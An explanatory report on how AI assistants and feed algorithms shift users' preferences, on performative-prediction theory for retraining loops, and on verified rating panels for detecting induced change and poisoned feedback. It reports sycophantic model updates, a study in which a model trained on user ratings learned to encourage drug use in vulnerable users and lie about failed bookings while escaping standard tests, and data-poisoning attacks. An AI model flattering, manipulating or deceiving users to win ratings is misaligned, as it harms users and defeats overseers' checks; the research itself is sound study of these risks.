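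Participants' satisfaction with their real-world social interactions may be better evidence, since random assignment should have given the groups similar friends. It averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that being easily understood by a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge one another. That would be a change in the person, though satisfaction is not quite a preference. But the sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others, so people who followed it may simply have had worse conversations with their friends. The time participants spent with others did not change.

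Some of the preference for flattery appears without long exposure. In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three styles, without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than other participants to say their choice gave the most useful advice. A company's ratings could therefore show a majority preferring reassuring answers before its assistant had influenced anyone.

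Personalisation seems to matter less than repeated use. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had no information about the user, another had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third had their answers to a long survey. In every group, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session and rated it more competent and useful. They also became more accepting of friendship with chatbots and of telling them intimate things. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so something other than the chatbot may have caused these changes. Attitudes had little time to drift on their own in five days, but participants may have guessed what the researchers were looking for, or answered differently because they had seen the questions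 before.

People whose chatbot had no personal information, or only summaries of past conversations, became less comfortable asking other people for advice. Those whose chatbot had their survey answers did not, and they ended significantly more comfortable consulting experts than the group without personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot using survey answers seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person. This explanation is a guess, but because people were randomly assigned to the groups, the difference between them does suggest that a design choice can alter people's willingness to consult other humans.

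Surveys alone would have missed a slight difference in how participants behaved in this trial. All three groups reported similar levels of openness, but the number of personal disclosures in participants' messages grew faster when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

### Learning or wanting?

Researchers could separate new beliefs from new preferences by equalising what people know. They could let everyone try a chatbot on personal matters, measure their preferences once their opinions of it had settled, and only then assign some of them to further use. Any later change in preferences would be harder to attribute to learning about the chatbot. Researchers could also correct any mistaken beliefs at the end and see whether people's choices reverted. None of the chatbot trials reports such a test.

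The time course of a change gives some guidance on whether it comes from learning. People can learn quickly that a chatbot is kind, as the five-minute experiments show, so a change is less likely to be learning if it continues for weeks while opinions of the chatbot stay flat or decline. Kirk and colleagues' results partly fit that description. The other results are compatible with people having found a service better than they expected. The experiments do not address whether either kind of change is acceptable.

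### When the exposure stops

The chatbot trials took their main measurements on the last day of use, or minutes after the only conversation. Kirk and colleagues, however, followed up with people about a month after a single session. Those who had talked to a warmer model were not detectably more inclined to seek AI companionship than those who had talked to a colder one. This suggests that the effect of a brief exposure wears off, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a month of daily use.

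A field experiment on X, formerly Twitter, comes closer to testing reversal. X lets users choose between a chronological feed of the accounts they follow and a feed that an algorithm selects and orders. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to one feed or the other for seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Some users had the algorithm switched on, some had it switched off, and the rest kept the feed they already had.

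Switching the algorithm on moved political opinions to the right. People who switched from the chronological feed were 4.7 points more likely than those who stayed on it to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Their party allegiance and their hostility towards the other party did not change. Switching the algorithm off moved the same three measures by a point or less, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

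The experiment can't show whether the influence is permanent, because no participant had the algorithm switched on and then off again. Switching it on and switching it off were tested on different people. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand. They had actively selected it, and they were older and better educated on average than the others. Gauthier and colleagues found the same asymmetry after reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics, but they accept that unmeasured traits could still account for it.

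The study also found a plausible mechanism, a change in whom people followed. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm later followed at least one conservative account, against 8.0% of those who stayed. As a result, even the switchers' chronological feeds contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts. Turning the algorithm off would not remove those accounts, so part of the exposure would continue. An assistant's stored memories and custom instructions could similarly preserve some of a model's influence after a company rolls the model back.

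Other feed experiments show that the size of an effect depends on what the researchers change. In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), participants spent a week on each of Twitter's two feeds. The news they saw changed considerably, but their stated attitudes, mostly towards the platform and the news on it, stayed largely stable. More targeted changes have had more effect on polarisation. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues raised or lowered partisan hostility in 1,256 people's feeds for ten days, which changed how those people felt about the opposing party. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking systems with 9,386 users and found that they reduced polarisation. So a null result from switching off a whole algorithm doesn't show that the feed has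 no influence.

The closest study to a withdrawal test for AI is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), in which some participants temporarily gave up AI. Two weeks after the break ended, they reported using it less than a comparison group did. Usage records from 172 of them also showed a decline, but it was not statistically significant. If the reports are accurate, some of the demand for AI fades when people are without it. Participants may also have learned during the break that they could manage without AI, in which case learning would have reduced their use instead of increasing it.

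The longest-lasting effect on behaviour comes from a medical study. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) gave some patients a chatbot whose link expired after their visit to the doctor. Three to six months later, these patients were making no more visits than other patients, but they were still having more diagnostic tests. New habits among doctors are an unlikely cause, because the doctors did not change how they treated patients without the chatbot. The paper suggests that one exposure may have had a lasting effect on what patients want and ask for, or that they may have kept consulting other AI tools. They may also have learned that certain tests exist and kept asking for them.

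There is also some evidence that people's preferences are stable. The PRISM project, which collected the comparison about South Africa's president, had also asked participants in 2023 to describe how an AI system should behave. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 of them their old answers about 22 months later, and 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. Seeing the old answer probably encouraged people to stand by it, and the study had no comparison group. But the result is also compatible with the experiments, because people's particular choices can change while their general description stays the same. Someone who wants an assistant to be "honest and kind" in both years might still choose differently between a frank answer and a reassuring one.

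## What happens when a system retrains on preferences it has shaped?

The trials measured influence in one direction, from a system to its users. Retraining adds influence in the other direction, because each new version learns from people whom earlier versions influenced. Even a slight influence can then build up over many rounds. Measuring the system's accuracy may not reveal this, because its estimates of what people want can be correct the whole time.

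### A small lean, repeated

Suppose a person's taste for reassurance is a number from 0 to 10, and would settle at m = 4 if nobody interfered. In each round, the company reads the person's current preference without error and retrains the assistant to be slightly more reassuring than that, by a constant lean b. The preference then moves for two reasons. It returns part of the way towards m, at a rate a, and the assistant pulls it towards its own behaviour with strength k. The assistant is always b above the person, so the pull is always kb:

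next preference = current preference + a(m − current preference) + kb

The preference stops moving once the return cancels the pull:

fixed point = m + kb/a

With a = 0.05, k = 0.1 and b = 1, the person ends up at 6, two points from where they would have settled alone. If they start at m, the gap after 20 rounds is 2(1 − 0.95²⁰), or about 1.28. The learner's estimates of the person's preferences are accurate throughout, so a test that compared them with the person's current answers would find no error.

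| What the company does | Gap from m after 20 rounds | Gap in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Retrains every round, with a lean of 1 | 1.28 | 2 |
| Trains once, then leaves the assistant at m + 1 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Leans by 1 in the first round only | 0.04 | 0 |
| Retrains every round with a lean of 1, but the person never returns (a = 0) | 2 | Keeps growing |

Retraining triples the long-run change in this example. An assistant that stays at m + 1 pulls less as the person gets closer to it, so the person's distance from m levels off at kb/(a + k). A retrained assistant moves further from m each time the person gets closer to it.

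A one-off error is much less serious. One bad release moves the person by 0.1, and the gap then shrinks by 5% each round. The gap eventually fades whenever a is above zero, but slowly if a is very small.

The long-run gap depends on the ratio of k to a. If both were ten times smaller, the long-run gap would still be two points, but the gap after 20 rounds would be only 0.19. A short experiment could therefore miss most of a large effect. Nobody seems to have measured a or k for an AI assistant. A constant pull is also a simplification, because people may tire of a style, as they did of the warmer models in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

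### Accurate predictions, worse outcomes

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) introduced the general theory of such loops, called performative prediction, for models that affect what they predict. In one of its examples, a bank charges a high interest rate to a borrower it considers risky, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

Write θ for a model's parameters and ℓ(z; θ) for its loss, or error, on a piece of data z. Ordinary machine learning treats the distribution of the data as fixed. Here it depends on the model, through a distribution map D, so that deploying θ produces data from D(θ). The average loss of a deployed model is its performative risk:

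PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Repeated retraining takes the data that the current model θₜ produced and finds the model that fits them best:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model θ_S is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model:

θ_S = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_S)

A model θ_O is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk:

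θ_O = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A stable model performs best on the data that it produced, while an optimal model performs best when each model is judged on the data that it would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which could equally represent a user's choice between two answers. Suppose there are two types of user, X = 1 and X = −1. The model predicts that a user will pick the reassuring answer with probability 1/2 + θX. The true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ is the type's own leaning and ε is the effect of the prediction, perhaps because the assistant acts on it. For squared error, the solutions are:

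θ_S = μ/(1 − ε) and θ_O = μ/(1 − 2ε)

Let μ and ε both be 0.2. If the model treated everyone alike (θ = 0), users of the first type would pick reassurance 70% of the time. The stable model predicts 75%, which is exactly right, but only because using the model raised that rate by five points. The optimal model predicts 83%, while users pick reassurance 77% of the time. Its average squared error is still slightly lower than the stable model's (0.183 against 0.188) because it makes people's choices more predictable. Finding the optimal model therefore does not protect users if the loss measures only prediction error.

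A stable model can be as far from optimal as any model under comparison. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that predictions can match average outcomes exactly, even within every subgroup, and still have the highest performative risk of those models. Suppose that predicting someone will stop taking their medicine with probability p gives them exactly that probability of stopping. Every prediction is then correct on average. A model that predicts 50% for everyone is stable, but its squared error is 0.25, the worst possible here. A model that predicts 0% for everyone and one that predicts 100% both have zero error, but patients would be far better off with the first.

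### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

- The loss is β-smooth, so its gradient never changes more than β times as fast as the parameters or the data.
- The loss is γ-strongly convex, so it curves upwards by at least γ in every direction and has one clear minimum.
- The data respond weakly to the model. The distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′, and ε < γ/β.

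Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold. Under similar conditions, the stable model is within 2Lε/γ of any optimal one, where L limits how quickly the loss changes with the data.

If any of the three conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one example, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts 1/2 or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. With each retraining, the model's prediction switches between 0 and 1, and this continues forever. An assistant might alternate in a similar way if its users tired of reassurance as soon as most answers were reassuring.

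Abrupt responses occur in practice. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff get extra help, and graduation rates jump at the cutoff. They propose a mixture, which picks at random among the models from successive rounds. The mixture is approximately stable, however people respond, as long as the training method has low regret, meaning its average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. In the jumping example, a learner that retrains on all the data so far makes predictions that approach the optimal value of 1/2. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), by the same researchers, shows how to turn a stable mixture into a single stable model when the original conditions do hold.

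Farina and Perdomo also cover people with memory, such as listeners whose taste in music reflects every playlist a platform has recommended. There the guarantee is that no fixed model would have had a much lower average loss on the data that came in than the sequence of models actually used. This guarantee holds however people respond, so it cannot limit how far they move. The learner in the linear example meets it with zero error in every round, while the person moves two points.

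### Retraining an assistant

Companies often use iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which repeats the training with new comparisons of the latest assistant's answers in each round. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with small open models. The reward models came closer to the true preferences, although most methods gained little after the third round. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives.

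In that experiment, a larger reward model stood in for the human raters. Because this model never changed, old comparisons could not go out of date, which gave pooling an advantage. The results suggest that iteration can correct many flaws in a reward model, but they can't show what happens when the assistant changes its raters.

Iterated RLHF with real users probably violates the conditions for convergence. The Bradley-Terry model is normally fitted by minimising log loss, which, as Farina and Perdomo note, is not strongly convex unless the developer adds a penalty. The loss of a large neural network is generally not even convex in its parameters, and nobody knows how sensitive users' preferences are to those parameters. The original theorem also requires a given model to produce the same data whenever a company deploys it, but someone who has used a reassuring assistant for a year may react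 differently to a frank one than a new user would. Retraining may still converge, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

An assistant also acts over whole conversations, where one answer affects what the user says next. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends the theory to policies that change both the rewards and the probabilities of what happens next (the transitions). A stable policy earns the most reward in the environment it has created, but it may not be optimal, because another policy could earn more once the environment has responded to that policy.

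The paper's simplest example has one state and two actions, which could be frank and reassuring answers. If the policy gives frank answers with probability θ, a frank answer earns 1/2 − εθ and a reassuring one earns 1/2 + εθ, perhaps because people value comfort more when they don't always get it. A policy that is never frank is stable and earns 0.5 per answer. If ε is 0.2, a policy that is frank a quarter of the time earns 1/2 + ε/8, or 0.525, so it is better even by the company's own measure. Retraining would still abandon it, because reassuring answers earn 0.55 under it and frank ones only 0.45.

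Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the learner adds a large enough penalty, which favours policies that spread their actions widely. The required penalty grows with 1/(1 − γ)⁴, where γ here is the weight on future rewards. At γ = 0.99 that factor is 100 million, so the guarantee has little practical use for a system that plans far ahead.

Mixtures help less here than they do in prediction. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) distinguishes local stability, where no small adjustment would improve the policy, from global stability, where no other policy would do better in the environments that already exist. A learner can reach local stability without any assumption about how people respond, but even a mixture may be unable to reach global stability. An assistant that improves in small steps could therefore stop changing even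 though a very different assistant would suit its current users better.

### False ratings inside the loop

An attacker can also poison the data used for retraining. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* analyses an attacker who falsifies a fraction ε of the data in every round. The defence estimates each component of the reward-related gradient by finding the median, discarding the fraction ε of values furthest from it and averaging the rest. If the environment responds weakly enough to the policy, retraining ends near a stable policy. The attack's contribution to the error bound is proportional to √ε, so reducing the falsified share from 4% to 1% halves that contribution.

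The researchers tested this on an 8 × 8 grid where a square's reward fell as the policy visited it more often. With 1% of the data corrupted, ordinary averaging made the policy swing from round to round, and larger false rewards made the swings wider. The size of the false rewards barely affected the trimmed version, but both versions did worse when a higher share of the data was false. The penalty was 0.001, far below what Mandal and colleagues' theorem requires, so retraining can settle in some cases the theorem does not cover.

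Like trimming suspect labels, this defence is designed to recover the result that clean data would give, so the system's own influence remains. A long attack adds to that influence. In the linear example, false ratings that make the learner overestimate the person's preference by 0.1 in every round add 0.1 to the lean and eventually move the person by another 0.2. Once the company removes the false ratings, that extra change fades at the rate a, but the change from the original lean remains.

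### Evidence from real and simulated users

The best-known cases of training on user feedback suggest that ratings can reward flattery and other harmful behaviour. None shows that a system changed its users' preferences and then learned from the changed preferences.

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 combined several changes, including ones involving user ratings, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. In an A/B test before the release, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It completed the rollout on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to reduce the flattery, and began a full rollback the next day.

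OpenAI therefore used user approval both as a training signal and as evidence that the update was safe to release. That check is weak because it shares the bias of the signal it is meant to test. But OpenAI did not report retraining the model on the feedback this version received. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had not fully accounted for how interactions evolve over time, and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if users come to regret flattery, but it would help less if their tastes shifted to match the assistant's behavior, because they would still be satisfied.

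In an earlier experiment, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by today's standards, over many rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging therapy clients to use drugs and telling customers that failed bookings had succeeded. When only 2% of the therapy clients would reward such encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background and behaved properly with the rest. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change.

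The remedies were unreliable. Mixing in safety data helped little in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant then learned to talk customers out of booking.

Language models played the users, and their rules for giving feedback never changed, so the experiment could not change anyone's preferences. One setting came closer, because simulated users who took harmful advice had a good experience and rated later messages more highly. But the researchers built in that response and describe the set-up as unrealistic. Their results are good evidence that a learner can find and exploit people whose ratings are easy to win, but they leave open whether those people would come to want different things.

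Real users also rate some worrying conversations highly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, used automated analysis to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, such as those in which Claude confirmed a story of persecution or wrote all of a user's messages in a romance. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

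In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the riskier answer, so training on either signal would not reliably discourage this behaviour. Sharma and colleagues note that the ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. If so, the preference may have existed before the assistant.

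The share of risky conversations in the feedback data rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Retraining on preferences the system had shaped could produce such a rise, but so could growing trust in AI or a change in who leaves feedback. The researchers draw no conclusion about the cause. They examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't track how a person's preferences changed over months.

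The researchers did find some effects on users. Some people adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed and acted on them, which is a change of belief. Others sent messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Their regret suggests that their preferences had not changed, since they still judged the messages by their own standards. The researchers found no confirmed case of distorted value judgements, but they could have detected one only if the user recognised the harm during the same conversation. Someone whose preferences had changed might see nothing to regret and might well give the conversation a thumbs-up.

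## Can a verified panel detect induced change?

A verified panel of the assistant's users can expose fake accounts but does not detect induced change. Adding a second panel of people who have not used the assistant can reveal induced change, if those people are comparable to the users and the assistant has not influenced them indirectly. Both conditions are becoming harder to meet.

### What verification proves

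At best, verification proves that each panel member is a real person, takes part only once and reports their own view. Poisoned feedback fails at least one of these conditions, so a gap between the panel's feedback and the open feedback is a useful warning of poisoning. But verification does not show how panel members came to hold their views.

Suppose again that the assistant caused the whole rise in its users' preference for reassuring answers, from 40% to 58%. The preference would also rise to about 58% in a panel of verified users. The company would find no gap between the panel and its open feedback, and would rightly conclude that the ratings were genuine. But it would be wrong to conclude that its users would have wanted more reassurance without the assistant's influence. A more representative panel wouldn't help, because its preferences would match the users' changed preferences even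 more closely.

Even honest reporting is hard to verify. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) note that a leading survey provider advertises "100% human, ID-checked participants". Some of those participants ask a chatbot for their answers. In one pilot, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question, which suggests chatbot use but doesn't prove it. After the researchers blocked pasting and added other protections, 4.7% still tried, and a few participants who passed every check gave identical nonsensical answers. Rilla and colleagues also cite a study in which up to 24% of crowd workers used language models after being asked not to.

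A panel member who asks the assistant which of two answers is better will report the assistant's preference as that of a verified human. This is a particular problem when the panel is meant to detect the assistant's influence.

### Two panels

The remedy is to verify both people who have been exposed to the assistant and people who haven't. Suppose the company recruits both groups in January and shows everyone the same pairs of answers then and again in December. This time the rise has several causes.

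| Group | Prefer reassurance, January | Prefer reassurance, December | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open feedback | 40% | 58% | +18 |
| Verified panel, exposed | 40% | 52% | +12 |
| Verified panel, unexposed | 40% | 43% | +3 |

The unexposed panel estimates N₁, the share of users who would have preferred reassurance in December had the assistant not acted. The three parts of the rise are then:

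drift = 43 − 40 = 3 points

induced change = 52 − 43 = 9 points

corruption = 58 − 52 = 6 points

With only the exposed panel, the company would have found the 6 points of corruption and accepted the other 12 as a genuine change in taste. That change was genuine, but the assistant caused three quarters of it.

The corruption figure also implies how large the attack was. If honest users choose reassurance 52% of the time and fake accounts always choose it, the fake accounts must supply 12.5% of December's ratings to bring the overall rate to 58%.

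### What the sum takes for granted

The calculation needs four assumptions: equal trends, a panel that resembles the crowd, additivity and no spillover.

Equal trends means that without the assistant, the exposed people would have changed by as much as the unexposed people did. Starting at the same 40% doesn't guarantee this. If the unexposed panel is mostly pensioners, a year of layoffs may barely affect it. If the layoffs alone would have moved the users by 6 points instead of 3, induced change is 6 points instead of 9.

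The corruption estimate depends on the exposed panel resembling the honest part of the crowd. Heavy users probably leave more ratings than light users, and they may also change more. If the assistant moved the people behind the honest ratings by 12 points on average and the panel by 9, half of the apparent corruption is induced change. Records of how much each person used the assistant would help check this.

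The causes are only roughly additive, because the number of points each one adds depends partly on the others. Fake accounts that always choose reassurance add more points when honest users choose it less often. If honest users had stayed at 43%, the same fake accounts would have raised the total to 50.1%, adding 7.1 points instead of 6. Removing the assistant's influence would therefore lower the open figure by about 8 points, not 9.

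The remaining assumption, that the assistant had no effect on the unexposed panel, is probably the least secure.

### When the influence spreads

People who never open the assistant still talk to people who do, and they read text that it helped to write. Suppose the unexposed panel received a third of the effect in this way. Write I for the induced change among users and d for drift:

exposed panel: d + I = 12

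unexposed panel: d + I/3 = 3

Subtracting gives 2I/3 = 9, so induced change is 13.5 points and drift is −1.5. Without the assistant, people would have come to like reassurance slightly less. The company would have underestimated its influence by a third and got the direction of drift wrong.

More generally, if a share s of the effect reaches the unexposed panel, induced change is 9/(1 − s) points and drift is the rest of the 12 points.

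| Share of the effect that reaches unexposed people | Induced change | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 3 |
| A third | 13.5 | −1.5 |
| Half | 18 | −6 |
| A fifth, in the opposite direction | 7.5 | 4.5 |

The panels would give the same answers in every row, so their data cannot tell the company which row is true.

This kind of comparison, which subtracts one group's change from another's, is known as difference-in-differences. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) breaks down what it measures:

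measured difference = direct effect + spillover onto exposed people − spillover onto unexposed people

The company wants the sum of the first two terms, because N₁ describes a world in which the assistant influenced nobody, including the friends of its users. The last term is the error. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) describes the usual worry that "contamination" of the comparison group pushes the measured difference towards zero, but shows that spillovers in general can bias it in either direction. An assistant's influence could push the measured difference away from zero if people who avoid AI react against the way the assistant talks.

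Some evidence suggests that language models influence people indirectly. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) cites studies in which wording typical of these models has entered human speech and writing. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) cites an experiment in which an AI system's influence carried over into unrelated interactions between people. Neither finding gives a value for s. People can adopt a chatbot's vocabulary without coming to prefer its advice, so s = 1/3 is only an illustration.

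A company could try to estimate s by varying how many people have access in different towns. Suppose unexposed people end at 43% in towns full of users but at 38.5% in towns where nobody has access. The 4.5-point gap is an estimate of the spillover, and it matches the case in which a third of the effect spreads. But this works only if influence stays within towns. Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026), in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*, note that researchers rarely observe how influence actually spreads and that geography is only a proxy for it. They simulated a policy that spread between neighbouring US counties, and found that misjudging its reach left affected counties in the comparison group. Influence that spreads through group chats and social media would be even harder to confine.

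### How many people the panels need

Small panels may miss an effect even if every assumption holds. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. To compare shares p₁ and p₂, each group needs roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting the 9-point gap between 43% and 52% takes about 480 people per group. Detecting the 3-point drift from 40% to 43% takes more than 4,200 per group, because a difference a third as large requires about nine times as many people. The company can roughly halve the 4,200 by questioning the same people in both months, if their two answers correlate at about 0.5.

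The formula assumes one answer per person. Asking each person more questions reduces the number of people needed, but less than proportionally, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If each member judges 20 pairs and any two of their answers correlate at 0.3, about 160 people per group are needed instead of 480.

Spillover makes induced change harder to detect because it shrinks the measured difference between the panels. If the true effect is 9 points and a third of it reaches the unexposed panel, the panels differ by only 6 points, and each needs nearly 1,100 people to detect it.

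Detecting an effect is also easier than measuring it. With 480 people per group and an observed gap of 9 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 15 points. The company would know that its assistant had probably changed people's preferences, but not whether the change was minor or accounted for most of the rise.

Existing trials are not much larger than this. In the five-day trial of personalised chatbots, Akbulut and colleagues aimed for 380 people in each group, enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations with at least 90% probability. A gap of 9 points on a yes-or-no choice is smaller than that, at about 0.18 standard deviations. A company with millions of users could afford a large panel of them, but might struggle to find 480 suitable people who have never used its product.

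### If the trusted group is not clean

Research on data poisoning shows that a trusted reference can fail badly when it contains a few bad entries. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested five defences that rely on a small set of clean data. One of them, trained with 100 trusted images, caught 99.95% of poisoned images. With a single poisoned image in the trusted set, it caught 3.11%. Another defence removes hidden triggers from a trained model. It let about 13% of attacks succeed when its 1,000 trusted images were all clean, and 82% when eight of them were poisoned. A training method designed to tolerate wrong labels was less fragile, losing about nine points of accuracy when 20 of its 100 trusted labels were wrong.

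Later defences have often kept the same requirement. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) built a defence that removes training examples whose errors change differently during training from those of 250 trusted examples. On one image dataset, it cut the average success rate of several simultaneous attacks to 8%, compared with 64% for other defences. But the researchers assume the 250 examples are guaranteed to be clean.

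These results are a reason not to use a panel to train an automatic filter for everyone else's ratings. They matter less for the two-panel comparison, which uses only averages. If one person in 100 on the unexposed panel is an impostor who always chooses reassurance, that panel's result rises from 43% to about 43.6%. Secret exposure causes a larger error if it is common. If a fifth of the supposedly unexposed people were using the assistant and had changed as much as other users, a true effect of 9 points would be measured as 7.2 points.

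A verified panel can also reveal corruption that ordinary tests miss. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on data with some labels reversed at random. With 10% reversed, a small model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, too little to alarm most developers. More sensitive tests detected the damage, but they required either training several models or having data known to be clean, which a verified panel could supply.

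### How reliable are the answers?

An honest answer from a verified person can still be a poor measure of what that person wants. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared ratings from people in the PRISM dataset who had rated nearly identical exchanges more than once. About 20% of the 683 pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The rate for the median person was higher, at 56%, presumably because some people contributed many consistent pairs. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

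Random inconsistency makes the two panels look more alike. Suppose one answer in ten flips by chance. About 18% of repeated answers would then disagree, which is near the top of the range that Keswani and colleagues found for choices about kidney patients. The exposed panel would end at 51.6% and the unexposed panel at 44.4%. The gap would shrink from 9 points to 7.2, so the company would need about 750 people per group instead of 480.

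Inconsistent people may have different views from everyone else, so removing them may not be a good solution. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Excluding the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the requests. A company that screened its panel for consistency could therefore end up with one that no longer resembled its users, and might mistake the difference for corruption.

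Asking people to explain their choices may also be an unreliable check. Wu tested it with 50 participants, who chose which of two AI answers was better and then, on some trials, had to justify the choice. In 200 of these trials, the page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. They failed to object 91% of the time. One participant justified the answer they had rejected by calling it specific and accurate.

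Participants had made their original choices before the swap, so the result doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong. It does show that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of a firm preference. Some justifications also matched the original choice, so people may have remembered more than they let on. The check could also change the preferences it is meant to verify. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people who accepted a swapped face as their own choice carried that false preference into later choices.

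The conditions under which people answer may matter too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress or distress during the work could change which answers people reward. They extend the Bradley-Terry model so that the score depends on the rater's state s as well as on the answer:

P(A preferred to B) = average over s of σ(r(x, A | s) − r(x, B | s))

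Averaging many answers removes most of the effect if each person's state varies independently around a stable view, but it doesn't help if a heavy workload pushes everyone in the same direction. The researchers have a plan for testing this hypothesis but have not measured the effect. Still, guarding against it is easy. If both panels answer in the same week, for the same pay and after the same tasks, a shared bias should largely cancel when the company subtracts one result from the other.

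The same precaution doesn't protect the corruption estimate, which compares paid panel members with ordinary users. Someone who rates an answer during a quarrel may want more comfort than a panel member who is paid to read the same answer. Timing also matters. *Deflecting the Value Compass* reports that talking with a language model temporarily shifted people's values towards a personal focus. A company that questions its exposed panel right after a conversation could mistake a temporary change for a lasting one.

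Repeated questioning can itself change people, an effect that survey researchers call panel conditioning. Panel members may think more about a subject because they expect to be asked about it again, or they may learn which answers lead to extra questions. If this affects both panels equally, it biases the estimate of drift but not the estimate of induced change. A company can check for it by recruiting new people to each panel in December and comparing their answers with the original members' answers.

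The unexposed panel is also hard to keep unexposed, because its members must read an assistant's answers to judge them. A member who compares 20 pairs every month reads 480 answers a year. Having members compare answers written by people, and only in January and December, would reduce the exposure but not remove it.

### Who has not been exposed?

People unexposed to AI systems are becoming scarce. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026, up 200 million in two months, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (IT之家, 2026). *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of US adults in May 2026 had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025.

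*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower figure from a February survey of 5,119 US adults, of whom 49% use chatbots at all. The two surveys asked different questions three months apart, and people may not always recognise a language model inside another product. People who don't use chatbots may still read AI output elsewhere. In the February survey, 60% said they read the AI summaries above search results, and another 10% were not sure. So at most about 40% of adults could have avoided both chatbots and summaries, and the true share is probably lower.

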